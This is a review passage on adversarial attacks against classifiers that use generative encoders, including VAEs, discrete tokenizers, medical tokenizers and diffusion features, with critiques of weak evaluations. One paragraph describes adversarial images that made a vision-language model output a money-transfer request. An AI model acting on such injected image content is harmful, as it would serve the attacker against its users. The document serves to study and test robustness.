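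A small experiment by Korshunova and colleagues shows that compression need not select the features that are hardest to attack. Each input has two numbers and one of two equally likely labels. The sign of the first number always matches the label, and its size is anywhere between 0 and 10. The sign of the second number matches in 90% of cases, but its size is never above 1. A classifier needs only one bit, the sign of the first number. If it used only this bit, it would keep 90% accuracy even if an attacker could shift both numbers by 1. In practice, the bottleneck classifier also relied on the second number, so an attack that shifted only that number by 1 could fool it. They list several possible causes, including the training algorithm and the use of an approximate loss.

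### Gradients that fade inside an autoencoder

A network can obfuscate gradients even without a deliberate defence. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each layer's transposed weight matrix, and the matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different directions. If three successive layers each shrink the relevant direction by a factor of 100, a millionth of the gradient is left.

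Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, found such near-zero singular values in many layers of NVAE and in the last encoder layer of DiffAE, an autoencoder whose decoder is a diffusion model. Their attack, GRILL, maximises the product

$$\delta^*\sum_k\delta_k$$

where $\delta^*$ is the distance between the reconstructions of the original and perturbed images, and $\delta_k$ is the distance between their activations after layer $k$. By the product rule, the gradient is

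$$\Big(\sum_k\delta_k\Big)\nabla\delta^*+\delta^*\sum_k\nabla\delta_k$$

Suppose the output distance is 2 with a gradient of 0.001, and the activations of one early layer differ by 3 with a gradient of 0.5. An attack on the output alone uses the gradient of 0.001. The product of the two distances has a gradient of $3\times0.001+2\times0.5=1.003$. Almost all of it comes from the early layer, where the gradient has passed through few matrices.

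In the GRILL experiments, a single perturbation within an L∞ radius had to work for all images. GRILL distorted NVAE's reconstructions about 38% to 57% more than the baseline attacks on the codes, and DiffAE's about 14% to 16% more than the strongest baseline. For a β-VAE, whose layers had no extremely small singular values, GRILL was no better than the best existing attack. A further test added a defence that refines each code by random search before decoding, and the attack took this defence into account. GRILL's advantage over the strongest baseline then reached up to 102% for NVAE and 78% for the β-VAE, so these defended models were considerably less stable than they had appeared under the baseline attacks.

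These attacks were untargeted, and no classifier read the codes, so the percentages do not translate into hit rates. The mechanism is still relevant because a gradient from a classifier head has to pass through the same encoder layers. An attacker with a target label could try the equivalent for code matching by matching a guide image's early-layer activations as well as its code. Until someone tries this on a deep encoder, a low hit rate against that encoder may only reflect a faded gradient.

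### Bottlenecks for communication

In task-oriented communication, a small device compresses an image with a bottleneck encoder and sends the result to a remote classifier. *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues, 2024) compares two designs. The deep design puts the bottleneck just before the final layer and trains the network with labels, much as Alemi and colleagues did. The shallow design replaces the first layers of a pre-trained network with a small variational autoencoder, which learns without labels to reproduce the features those layers would have computed. A camera can run the shallow encoder, but the encoder's code has to be larger because it must serve tasks not known in advance. The reported rates work out to about 580 bits per CIFAR-10 image for the shallow design and 32 for the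 deep one.

The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed from classifiers built on ResNet-50. ImageNet64 is ImageNet with its images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset and attack | No bottleneck | Shallow bottleneck | Deep bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-step sign attack | 68.6 | 42.9 | 34.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner | 88.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
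| SVHN, one-step sign attack | 68.3 | 53.2 | 45.2 |
| SVHN, Carlini and Wagner | 93.3 | 18.1 | 15.3 |
| ImageNet64, one-step sign attack | 39.7 | 28.9 | 23.1 |
| ImageNet64, Carlini and Wagner | 34.1 | 10.0 | 5.4 |

The loss of 88.9 points on CIFAR-10 exceeds the paper's clean accuracy of about 85%, so the figures are not fully consistent. The shallow encoders did worse than the deep ones but much better than networks without a bottleneck. Two other attacks and two other network sizes gave the same ranking, except that the shallow encoder lost slightly less accuracy than the deep one under a one-step attack on SVHN.

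The ranking depends on attacks that were probably too weak. Against the bottleneck models, the crude one-step attack did several times more damage than Carlini and Wagner's iterated attack. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the order was reversed for networks without a bottleneck. Furutanpey and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks coping better with strong changes to a few important pixels than with faint changes to many. But Carlini and Wagner's attack can make its perturbation as large as necessary, so with useful gradients it should have succeeded on most images. The pattern resembles two of the signs of obfuscation listed above, although the comparison is not exact because only the one-step attack works within a fixed radius. A codec also has to round its codes before it can send them as bits, and rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which can leave an attack without useful gradients.

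Furutanpey and colleagues ran standard attacks from a software library on each model separately, using that model's own gradients, but did not adapt the attacks to the encoder. They report no restarts, no averaging over random codes, no substitute for the gradient of a rounding step and no checks for gradient obfuscation. Their results show that bottlenecks help against standard attacks, but not how much of that protection would remain against attacks adapted to the encoder.

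One experiment in the paper did use an attack designed for VAEs, the code matching of Tabacof and colleagues, on MNIST with the digit 1 as the target. On the smallest network, ResNet-18, the classifier labelled 1,802 of the 10,000 test images as 1s with a deep bottleneck and 927 without one. These counts include real 1s, and the test set has 1,135 of them. The bottleneck model therefore labelled between 7.5% (if every real 1 kept its label) and 20.3% (if none did) of the other 8,865 images as 1s. The count without a bottleneck is lower than the number of real 1s, so it gives no clear sign that the attack pushed the model towards the target.

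The two larger networks also produced more 1s with a bottleneck than without one. Here the bottleneck made the targeted attack more effective, the opposite of its effect in the table. Even the best hit rate was low, however.

### Classifying the reconstruction

A decoder allows a different defence, in which the system decodes the code, re-encodes the reconstruction and uses the classifier's label for this second code. Kos and colleagues introduced this loop to measure attacks, but they also report that it improves the classifier's accuracy "by 60% on average" under the attacks they examined.

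The reported average improvement of 60% must mean percentage points. Under the attack through the head, accuracy before the loop was 0% for nine of the ten target digits, and a relative improvement of 60% would leave it at 0%. The 60-point figure is hard to reproduce, though. In the detailed MNIST results for this attack, accuracy after the loop averages 48%, a gain of about 48 points. The average of 60 may include other attacks or models, but the paper doesn't give the calculation.

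The benefit is much smaller when the attacker aims at the code itself:

| Attack on MNIST | Accuracy after the loop | Hit rate after the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Through the head | 48% | 22% |
| Matching the average code of the target digit | 15% | 78% |
| Matching the code of one target image | 4% | 76% |

Code matching usually defeats the loop, even though it was not designed to, because the decoder tends to draw the target digit from a matched code. An attacker can also optimise against the loop directly by backpropagating through the whole chain, since the encoder, the decoder, the second pass through the encoder and the head are all differentiable. The main obstacle is the computing time that the extra passes add.

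A system could instead compare the labels before and after the loop and reject the image if they differ. About 22% of the images attacked through the head would pass this check with the target label, since the head almost always outputs the target before the loop and still does so for 22% of the images after it. If the head also gives most of the matched codes the target label before the loop, as one would expect, code matching would get far more images past the check.

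### Rejecting images that reconstruct badly

The system can also reject an image if the reconstruction error, the difference between the input and its reconstruction, is too large. With an ordinary head, this check can miss the case described earlier, in which the head outputs the target label but the decoder still reconstructs the original digit. The reconstruction then resembles the input, so the error may be small enough for the system to accept the wrong label.

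Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, close this gap by tying the label to the position of the code. They give each class $y$ a fixed centre $c_y$ in the code space and train the encoder $e$ and decoder $\mathrm{dec}$ to minimise

$$\big\|x-\mathrm{dec}(e(x)+\text{noise})\big\|^2+\alpha\,\big\|e(x)-c_y\big\|^2$$

The system has no separate classification head and gives each image the label of the centre nearest its code. For MNIST the centres are 1.41 apart, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.018. The system rejects an image if its code is too far from the nearest centre or if its reconstruction error is too large. To pass as a 9, an attacked 4 must have a code close to the centre for 9s. The decoder should then draw a 9, which doesn't match an input that still looks like a 4.

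One can express this conflict as a lower limit on the perturbation. Let $\tau$ be the largest L2 distance that the system accepts between an input and its reconstruction, and let $R$ be the distance from the original image to the nearest image that the decoder can draw from an accepted code of the target class. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|\delta\|_2\ \ge\ R-\tau$$

If $R$ is 7 and $\tau$ is 4, every successful perturbation has an L2 norm of at least 3, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. If blurry reconstructions force the designer to raise $\tau$ to 6, this minimum falls to 1. When Ghosh and colleagues let the encoder set its own noise level, reconstructions became blurrier, the threshold had to rise, and the system rejected far fewer adversarial images. To get a guarantee from the inequality, someone must compute $R$, which requires finding the nearest image the decoder can produce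 from the target region. That region may also contain codes that decode to something other than the target class. Ghosh and colleagues argue that such codes are unlikely so close to a centre, but they don't prove that there are none.

On clean MNIST images, the checks reduced accuracy from 99.67% to 97.97%. The system rejected 1.81% of the images and mislabelled 0.22%. On SVHN, it rejected 2.62% and mislabelled 4.58%. Attacks that ignored the decoder did poorly. The system accepted and mislabelled at most 3.89% of images from the one-step sign attack on MNIST at any radius tested, and it rejected every image that PGD produced with the library's default settings.

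Ghosh and colleagues recognised that an attacker who knows about the decoder and the thresholds is a harder test. For this white-box attack, write $x'=x+\delta$ for the perturbed image. They minimise

$$\Big(\frac{\|x'-\mathrm{dec}(e(x'))\|^2}{\tau_{\text{dec}}}\Big)^{a}+\Big(\frac{\text{distance of }e(x')\text{ from }c_t}{\tau_{\text{enc}}}\Big)^{b}+\|\delta\|^2$$

where $c_t$ is the centre of the target class, $\tau_{\text{dec}}$ and $\tau_{\text{enc}}$ are the two thresholds, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ are greater than 1, so that the loss rises steeply once a threshold is exceeded. They attacked 100 random images of each class, on both MNIST and SVHN, with each of the other nine classes as the target. None of the 9,000 attacks per dataset succeeded. The system either classified the image correctly or rejected it.

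Few defences in this field have faced a test like this one, which is properly targeted and includes the check in the attack. But a hit rate of exactly zero raises questions about the attack. A clean picture of the target digit would normally pass both checks, so an attack that is free to make any change should succeed eventually. Either the size penalty must have held it back or the optimiser must have got stuck. Lowering the weight on $\|\delta\|^2$ until the attack starts to succeed, then measuring the perturbations, would show which. Ghosh and colleagues describe only one objective, optimised from a perturbation of zero, and mention no restarts.

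The SVHN result is suspicious for another reason. The system accepts and mislabels 4.58% of clean SVHN images, so a random sample of 1,000 should contain about 46 of them. For each of these images, one of the nine target labels is the wrong label the system already gives it, so about 46 of the 9,000 attacks should succeed without any change to the image. The attack by Ghosh and colleagues succeeded less often than that, unless they excluded images that were misclassified before the attack, which they don't mention doing.

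Earlier defences based on generative models give reason for caution, since Ghosh and colleagues list three that other researchers had already broken. MagNet detected adversarial images by their reconstruction error, Defense-GAN replaced each image with the closest one a generator could produce, and PixelDefend changed images to make them more probable under a generative model.

Maggipinto, Terzi and Susto (2020), in *β-Variational Classifiers Under Attack*, study both robustness and detection in models that classify images and can also generate them. A detector of this kind faces the same question about an attacker who knows of it. If $r(x')$ is the detector's score and the system rejects scores above $\tau$, the attacker can minimise

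$$\ell\big(h(e(x')),t\big)+c\,\max\big(0,\ r(x')-\tau\big)$$

within a fixed radius. The second term is zero as long as the image passes the check, so it affects the search only when the detector would reject the image. A tester should raise $c$ until the results pass, use several starting points, and count as hits only those images that get the target label and that the system accepts. A detection rate measured on perturbations that ignored the detector is an upper estimate of what it would achieve here.

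An attacker can also do harm by getting an image rejected. A rejection may be enough for someone who wants a surveillance system to miss an object, unless a person looks at every rejected image. In the MNIST test with the one-step attack, the share of rejected images rose steadily with the radius. Ghosh and colleagues try to recover the label of a rejected image by searching for the code whose decoded image matches it best, starting once from each class centre. This gave the correct label for 97% of images from the one-step attack at a radius of 0.06 and 87% at 0.30. They do not report an attack aimed at this second stage.

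Some classifiers use a generative model for each label instead of a head on a code, and choose the label with the largest $\log p(x\mid y)+\log p(y)$. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) found in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* that such classifiers were more robust than ordinary ones, and also rejected images with low likelihood. A head can use only what the encoder put into the code, but a likelihood depends on every pixel, so a perturbation has to make the whole image fit the target's model better than the correct label's. If the models are VAEs, an encoder still helps to estimate each likelihood, and an attacker can try to make it supply a poor code for the correct label. An autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, computes the likelihood exactly and has no encoder to attack. The comparison is differentiable in both cases, so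 a white-box attacker can still minimise the correct label's lead over the target.

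## Do discrete tokenizers and diffusion models make safer front ends?

Neither front end has proved safe against an attacker who computes gradients through it. Classifiers that read ordinary discrete tokenizers lost nearly all their accuracy to changes of two brightness levels out of 255. Classifiers that read the internal features of a diffusion model kept some accuracy under attack, but one of the published figures fell by more than half when retested. Nearly all of these experiments used untargeted attacks, so they report accuracy rather than how often an attack produced the attacker's chosen label.

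### Rounding the code

A discrete tokenizer is a generative encoder whose latent code is a list of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The encoder first computes a list of vectors $h_1,\dots,h_T$ from the image. A quantiser then replaces each vector with the nearest entry of a codebook, a learned list of vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$:

$$q_i=\arg\min_k\ \|h_i-e_k\|_2$$

The index $q_i$ is called a token. A decoder can rebuild the image from the tokens, and a language model can process them much as it processes words. A classifier head usually receives the chosen codebook entries rather than the indices. The version of TiTok discussed here encodes a 256-by-256 image as 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Each token holds 13 bits, so the whole code holds 1,664 bits, about a thousandth of the size of the uncompressed image.

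Rounding keeps the code unchanged until the encoder's output crosses the boundary between two codebook entries. Suppose the code is a single number, the entries are 0 and 1, and the encoder multiplies any change in the input by 5. The boundary lies at 0.5. If the encoder outputs 0.4, its output has to rise by 0.1 to reach the boundary, which takes an input change of 0.02. If it outputs 0.1, the rise has to be 0.4, which takes an input change of 0.08. The head's input stays at 0 below these sizes and jumps to 1 just above them, although the encoder's output has moved by only 0.1 or 0.4.

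Averaged over many coordinates, the protection from rounding can disappear. Suppose the encoder's outputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, so the quantiser rounds them all to 0. If an attack raises each output by 0.1, the tenth that started above 0.4 jump to 1 and the rest stay at 0. The average code value rises by 0.1, the same as without a quantiser. Rounding helps more if the outputs lie close to the codebook entries and far from the rounding boundaries. Training usually encourages this by penalizing the distance between outputs and codebook entries.

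### Gradients through a step function

Like the rounding step in a codec, the quantiser has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so an attack that backpropagates through it naively gets no gradient. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimate, which people also use to train tokenizers. In the forward pass the head receives the real codebook entry. In the backward pass the attacker treats the quantiser as if it had returned its input unchanged. One can write this as

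$$\tilde e=h+\mathrm{sg}(e_q-h)$$

where sg tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant. The value of $\tilde e$ is $e_q$, but its derivative with respect to $h$ is 1.

In the example above, let the margin of the current label over the target be 0.5 minus the rounded code. The true gradient of this margin with respect to the input is zero. The straight-through gradient is −5, so the attacker correctly raises the input, but this gradient doesn't show how far to raise it. The two inputs need changes of 0.02 and 0.08, but they have the same rounded code, so the linear estimate (margin divided by gradient length) is $0.5/5=0.1$ for both. An attacker therefore has to take several steps and check the label after each.

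### Attacks on general-purpose tokenizers

An attacker can also avoid the quantiser by working on the vectors in front of it. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, do this with a label-free attack that moves the vectors as far as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{T}\big\|h_i(x+\delta)-h_i(x)\big\|_2^2$$

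The attack needs neither the codebook nor the head. It is also untargeted, since it only pushes the code away from its original value.

They compared the label-free attack with an end-to-end attack, which uses labels and raises the loss of the whole classifier. They tested both on three classifiers, using 500 pictures from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The first classifier had a small transformer head on TiTok. The second had a linear head on FlexTok, a tokenizer with an adjustable number of tokens. The third used UniTok, whose code can be compared directly with the text of each class name. Both attacks ran AutoPGD for 100 iterations. The label-free attack was often nearly as effective as the end-to-end one, but it lagged at small perturbation radii.

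The gap was much larger on other systems. FuseLIP reads TiTok's tokens and classifies an image by comparing it with written labels. Its larger version classified 93.6% of clean Imagenette images correctly. At a radius of 2/255, accuracy fell to 70.5% under the label-free attack and to 2.6% under AutoAttack with straight-through gradients. At 4/255, it fell to 37.6% and 0%. A tester who ran only the label-free attack would have badly overestimated this classifier's robustness. The label-free attack, like code matching, is probably weaker than an attack through the head because a large change in the code need not be in a direction that affects the head's output.

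UniTok did even worse under AutoAttack, with 0.0% accuracy at 2/255 on Imagenette, ImageNet and Caltech101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. AutoAttack counts any wrong label as a success, so zero accuracy on ImageNet guarantees only that the targeted success rate is at least 0.1% when averaged over the 999 possible targets, although the real rate could be far higher.

An attack can change most of the tokens without changing the label. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that label-free attacks on FuseLIP that failed at a radius of 4/255 still changed about 125 of the 128 tokens on average. In a codebook with thousands of entries, neighbouring entries can be almost the same vector, so the head may receive nearly the same input even when the index changes.

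After a label-free attack with 2,500 iterations, TiTok's reconstructions were the most distorted of the three, while the subjects in FlexTok's were still clearly recognisable. Yet the attack was about equally effective against the classifiers, so here too a good reconstruction does not indicate a correct label. The comparison of reconstructions is based on a few displayed pictures, and the cause of the difference is unknown.

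The paper shows targeted attacks only as illustrated examples. Some use UniTok as a classifier, with a radius of 8/255 and 100 iterations. An end-to-end attack on a target class produced the target label, but the reconstruction still looked like the original. Matching the code of a target image changed both the label and the reconstruction. Kos and colleagues had found the same difference on digits with a continuous code. Other examples use a language model that describes pictures from UniTok's tokens. Matching the code of a panda photograph made the model describe a train as a panda, and an end-to-end attack made it output a request to transfer money. The paper gives no success rate for any of these examples, so they show that targeted attacks on tokenizers are possible but not how often they work.

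### Retraining only the encoder

The label-free attack also provides a way to train a more robust encoder. Bhagwatkar and colleagues search for the worst perturbation of each training image and then adjust the encoder's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big\|h_i^{\theta}(x+\delta)-h_i^{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where $h^{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the encoder before retraining. This resembles the smooth encoder of Cemgil and colleagues, which also pulls the codes of an image and its worst neighbour together. The difference is that the clean code is now fixed at its old position. The codebook, the decoder and every head that someone has already trained can therefore stay as they are.

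Training took one pass over ImageNet, with 10 attack steps per image. The next table gives the percentage of images the classifiers labelled correctly under AutoAttack.

| Classifier and test set | Training radius | No attack | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP on TiTok, Imagenette | none | 93.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| | 4/255 | 91.8 | 63.6 | 36.6 |
| | 12/255 | 87.0 | 71.4 | 51.0 |
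| UniTok, ImageNet | none | 67.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 4/255 | 66.9 | 31.9 | 10.5 |
| | 8/255 | 58.3 | 40.3 | 23.6 |
| | 12/255 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 25.6 |

The gains are large because accuracy under attack starts close to zero. On ImageNet, the encoder that resisted best at 4/255 lost 17 percentage points of clean accuracy and still failed on three quarters of attacked images. For UniTok, a training radius of 16/255 reduced both clean and attacked accuracy.

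These figures come from an attack that used the head and its labels. The retrained encoders look much more robust under the label-free attack. With UniTok trained at 8/255, ImageNet accuracy at a radius of 4/255 was 61.5% under the label-free attack and 23.6% under AutoAttack. For most of the retrained TiTok encoders, the label-free attack changed an average of 0.0 tokens, even among the attacks that the paper counts as successful. If no token changes, the head's input doesn't change either, so the model must already have misclassified those images.

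Training the whole classifier on labelled attacked images worked better on the task it was trained for, scoring 79.4% on Imagenette at 2/255 against 64.4% for the label-free method. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the paper gives the same 64.4% elsewhere for a smaller FuseLIP model with a different head. But a tokenizer trained this way transferred poorly to other tasks. Using it in FuseLIP for image retrieval reduced clean accuracy to 31.8%, from 69.2% with the original tokenizer. The label-free method was also faster, taking 1.17 seconds per training sample instead of 2.56.

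### Medical images: one tokenizer, two paths

A classifier can read the codebook entries directly (the token path) or the image that the decoder rebuilds from them (the reconstruction path). *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) tests both paths with four tokenizers on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and close-up photographs of skin lesions. LlamaGen VQ-16 has one codebook. UniTok uses eight codebooks in parallel, and MedITok has the same architecture but was trained on medical images. FSQ has no learned codebook and rounds each coordinate to fixed levels.

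Their attacks differ in what the gradient passes through:

- The direct attack raises the loss of the image classifier and ignores the tokenizer.
- The tokenizer-mediated attack raises the same classifier's loss, but backpropagates through the decoder, the quantiser and the encoder.
- The boundary-directed attack uses no labels. It pushes each vector towards the nearest boundary at which its token changes, and then keeps pushing.
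- A control version of the boundary-directed attack stops rewarding movement as soon as the token has changed.

Each task has only two labels, such as malignant and benign. The researchers did not choose a target, but raising the loss on the correct label amounts to targeting the other one, as with the face attributes. The boundary-directed attacks favour neither label.

The paper reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC of 0 means every diseased image scores below every healthy one. The direct attack reduced the AUC to 0.00. For the other attacks, the table gives averages over the three kinds of image at an L∞ radius of 2/255, with 256 images of each kind.

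| Tokenizer | Path | No attack | Tokenizer-mediated | Boundary-directed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16 | Reconstruction | 0.945 | 0.005 | 0.901 | 0.940 |
| | Token | 0.863 | 0.762 | 0.836 | 0.864 |
| UniTok | Reconstruction | 0.946 | 0.000 | 0.921 | 0.939 |
| | Token | 0.907 | 0.764 | 0.721 | 0.886 |
| MedITok | Reconstruction | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.923 | 0.951 |
| | Token | 0.919 | 0.744 | 0.239 | 0.868 |
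| FSQ | Reconstruction | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.850 | 0.842 |
| | Token | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.764 |

(The paper describes this radius once on a pixel scale from −1 to 1 and once in ordinary pixel terms, so the largest change is either one or two brightness levels.)

Loughzali and colleagues use "path-dependence" to mean that the same perturbation can ruin classification on one path and have little effect on the other. The tokenizer-mediated attack destroyed classification on the reconstruction path but did only moderate damage on the token path. The boundary-directed attack did more damage on the token path, though this was clear only for MedITok and, to a lesser extent, UniTok. A single number therefore can't describe how robust a tokenizer is.

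The token path may still be vulnerable to an attacker who uses labels. The tokenizer-mediated attack optimised the loss of the classifier behind the decoder, so it affected the head that reads the tokens only incidentally. None of the four attacks backpropagated from that head's own loss, through the quantiser, to the pixels, which would be the natural way to attack it. When AutoAttack did this to general-purpose tokenizers, it left almost no accuracy, so a proper attack on the token path would probably reduce accuracy far below the 0.74 to 0.78 in the table.

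The control attack helps separate the effect of changing tokens from the effect of moving vectors. On MedITok, both versions of the boundary-directed attack changed about 99% of the tokens. The control moved the vectors by 21.6 on average and the full attack by 50.2, and only the full attack did serious damage. Loughzali and colleagues conclude that harm comes from how far the vectors move past the boundary. Distance can't be the whole explanation, though, because on VQ-16 the full attack also moved the vectors about twice as far as the control, and the AUC on the token path only fell from 0.864 to 0.836. VQ-16's quantiser normalises each vector's length before choosing a codebook entry, but the attack computed its boundaries without this step, so some of the movement may have had no effect on the tokens.

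MedITok was the most accurate tokenizer on clean images and the most fragile on the token path. Training on medical images did not make it safer than UniTok, although their training may also differ in other ways.

The boundary-directed attack also transferred to LLaVA-Med, a language model that answers questions about medical images and uses MedITok as its image encoder. The attack had no access to the language model or the question. Loughzali and colleagues asked what kind of image or which body part was shown, and kept the 99 cases that the model answered correctly without an attack. The model still answered 59% of these correctly at a radius of 2/255, 13% at 4/255 and 1% at 8/255. Under the control attack at 8/255, it answered 98% correctly.

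An untargeted attack can still favour one answer, as it did on questions about disease. At 8/255, the model classified all six malignant lesions as benign, but only two of ten benign lesions as malignant. On retinas, it reported disease in all seven healthy eyes and missed it in three of ten diseased ones. The samples were very small, but an attacker who wants "benign" might succeed without choosing a target. One who wants "malignant" would probably need a targeted attack, which the study didn't run.

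None of the six defences in the study protected both paths. Adding random noise to the pixels raised MedITok's AUC on the token path from 0.104 to 0.828 under the boundary-directed attack at 8/255, but had almost no effect for VQ-16 and FSQ. An attacker could remove some of this gain by averaging gradients over the noise. Retraining the encoder raised MedITok's AUC only to 0.125. On the reconstruction path, retrained encoders and decoders fell to an AUC of about zero when the attacker backpropagated through them with straight-through gradients, except on FSQ.

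The medical result shows only that one form of retraining failed. It seems to contradict the gains that Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured with the same kind of gradients, but the medical encoders learned from only 128 images per dataset and with a different loss, and the collapse occurred on the reconstruction path.

### Radio signals, and an attack that bypassed the quantiser

The most favourable results for quantisation come from radio signals. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, sort short recordings into six classes by modulation, the scheme by which a transmitter encodes bits in a wave. The tokenizer compresses 2,048 numbers into 64 tokens from a codebook of 128 entries. The tokens take up 448 bits, 146 times fewer than the original numbers.

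One setup passes the attacked signal through a VAE or a VQ-VAE (a VAE with a quantised code) and gives the reconstruction to a separate classifier. With the VAE, at an L∞ radius of 0.1, the classifier kept 84% accuracy under the one-step sign attack and 54% under PGD. With the VQ-VAE, it kept more than 95% under both attacks for what the paper calls small to medium perturbations.

The paper calls these attacks white-box, but it describes taking the gradient of the separate classifier's loss with respect to the input signal, and only then passing the perturbed signal through the VQ-VAE. The attack was therefore apparently not computed through the quantiser, or even the encoder and decoder. The 95% result shows that the VQ-VAE removes most of a perturbation made for a different system. Medical tokenizers also reconstructed images well under some attacks, but an attack that backpropagated through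 the whole reconstruction path reduced the AUC to 0.013 or less.

The other arrangement is closer to a head on a generative encoder. It puts the quantiser inside the classifier and trains the whole model together on labels, without a decoder. Under a PGD attack at radius 0.1, this model had about 90% accuracy, while an otherwise similar classifier without a quantiser had about 33%. Their clean accuracies were 99.47% and 100%, respectively.

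Here the attack used the quantised model's own loss, so its gradient had to pass through the quantiser, but Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic don't say how. Their quantiser also chooses codebook entries at random, favouring nearer ones, and they don't mention averaging gradients over these choices or restarting the attack. Part of the advantage may therefore come from gradient obfuscation. Repeating PGD with straight-through gradients averaged over many random choices would settle this.

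All the attacks raised the loss on the correct label, so none targeted a chosen modulation. The radius can't be compared with radii used for images, because the inputs are normalised waveforms, not pixels.

### Features from a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, one takes an image $x_0$, mixes in a known amount of normal noise $\eta$ and trains a network to predict that noise:

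$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\eta$$

The step $t$ sets the amount of noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it.

The same network can serve as the front end of a classifier. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, proceed as follows:

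1. Choose a step $t$ and add the corresponding noise to the image.
2. Run the frozen denoising network once on the noisy image.
3. Take the activations after one of its blocks, a group of layers, and average them over the image to get a vector of fixed length.
4. Give that vector to a small head, either a single linear layer or a single attention layer. Only the head is trained on labels.

Training a network on noisy images may not teach it to ignore small adversarial perturbations, because noise is independent in each pixel, while an attacker can coordinate a perturbation across pixels. With $\bar\alpha_t=0.97$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 per pixel, nearly three times as large as a perturbation of 0.06. Averaging 100 pixels reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 0.017 but leaves the perturbation at about 0.06 if it has the same sign in every pixel.

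On ImageNet, a linear head on block 24 at step 90 had a clean accuracy of 61.9% and kept 46.3% under 10 steps of PGD. An attention head on the same block at step 150 had 74.3% and kept 39.0%. On CIFAR-10, Yagoda and colleagues ran more attacks:

| Head | Block | Step | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | AutoPGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8 | 10 | 81 | 81 | 61 | 60 | 4 |
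| Linear | 8 | 30 | 77 | 77 | 49 | 41 | 5 |
| Linear | 7 | 10 | 82 | 82 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Attention | 8 | 50 | 81 | 81 | 34 | 33 | 46 |
| Attention | 8 | 90 | 73 | 74 | 39 | 44 | 56 |
| Attention | 7 | 90 | 71 | 71 | 35 | 41 | 53 |

The paper recommends choosing the block and step by accuracy under AutoAttack, and finds that the step matters more. Averaged over blocks, accuracy under the stronger attacks rose as noise increased up to about step 150 and then fell, while clean accuracy was generally higher with less noise.

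Several results in the table suggest that the evaluation is unreliable. Ten-step PGD did not reduce accuracy at all, though the single-step sign attack reduced the first linear head's accuracy to 72%. The ImageNet results also come from 10-step PGD, so they are probably too high. AutoAttack includes a version of AutoPGD, so it should never leave accuracy higher than AutoPGD alone does, yet it did for all three attention heads. AutoAttack left the linear heads with at most 5% accuracy, which is no useful robustness.

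Yagoda and colleagues don't state the attack radius, and they name no target label.

### The retest

The first step adds new noise on every run, so an attacker should average the gradient over many draws. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, retested the attention head on block 8 at step 50 this way. Its accuracy was 17.3%, down from the 46.0% originally reported under AutoAttack. They call the new evaluation simple, so a stronger one might lower the accuracy further.

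They also tested a linear head on a different diffusion model with the added noise held fixed, which removes the randomness. This head was more robust to small perturbations than an ordinary classifier, but much less robust than a network trained on attacked images. Diffusion features therefore seem to resist small perturbations somewhat even without randomness, but not larger ones.

One can also train the diffusion model's encoder itself on attacked images. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues got 55.76% accuracy this way under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255, about half a percentage point more than the 55.27% for an ordinary network trained in a similar way.

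They got more out of the diffusion model by using it only during training. Their method trains an ordinary classifier on attacked images and also rewards it for producing internal features similar to those of a frozen diffusion model. In the same setting, this raised accuracy under attack from 55.27% to 57.71% and clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%. With 20 million generated images added to the training set, a similar network improved from 67.31% to 67.86% under attack. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack at 4/255 rose by 0.65 to 2.37 points. The finished classifier reads pixels and does not contain the diffusion model, so there is no generative encoder to attack. These tests, too, counted an attack as successful if it caused any wrong label.
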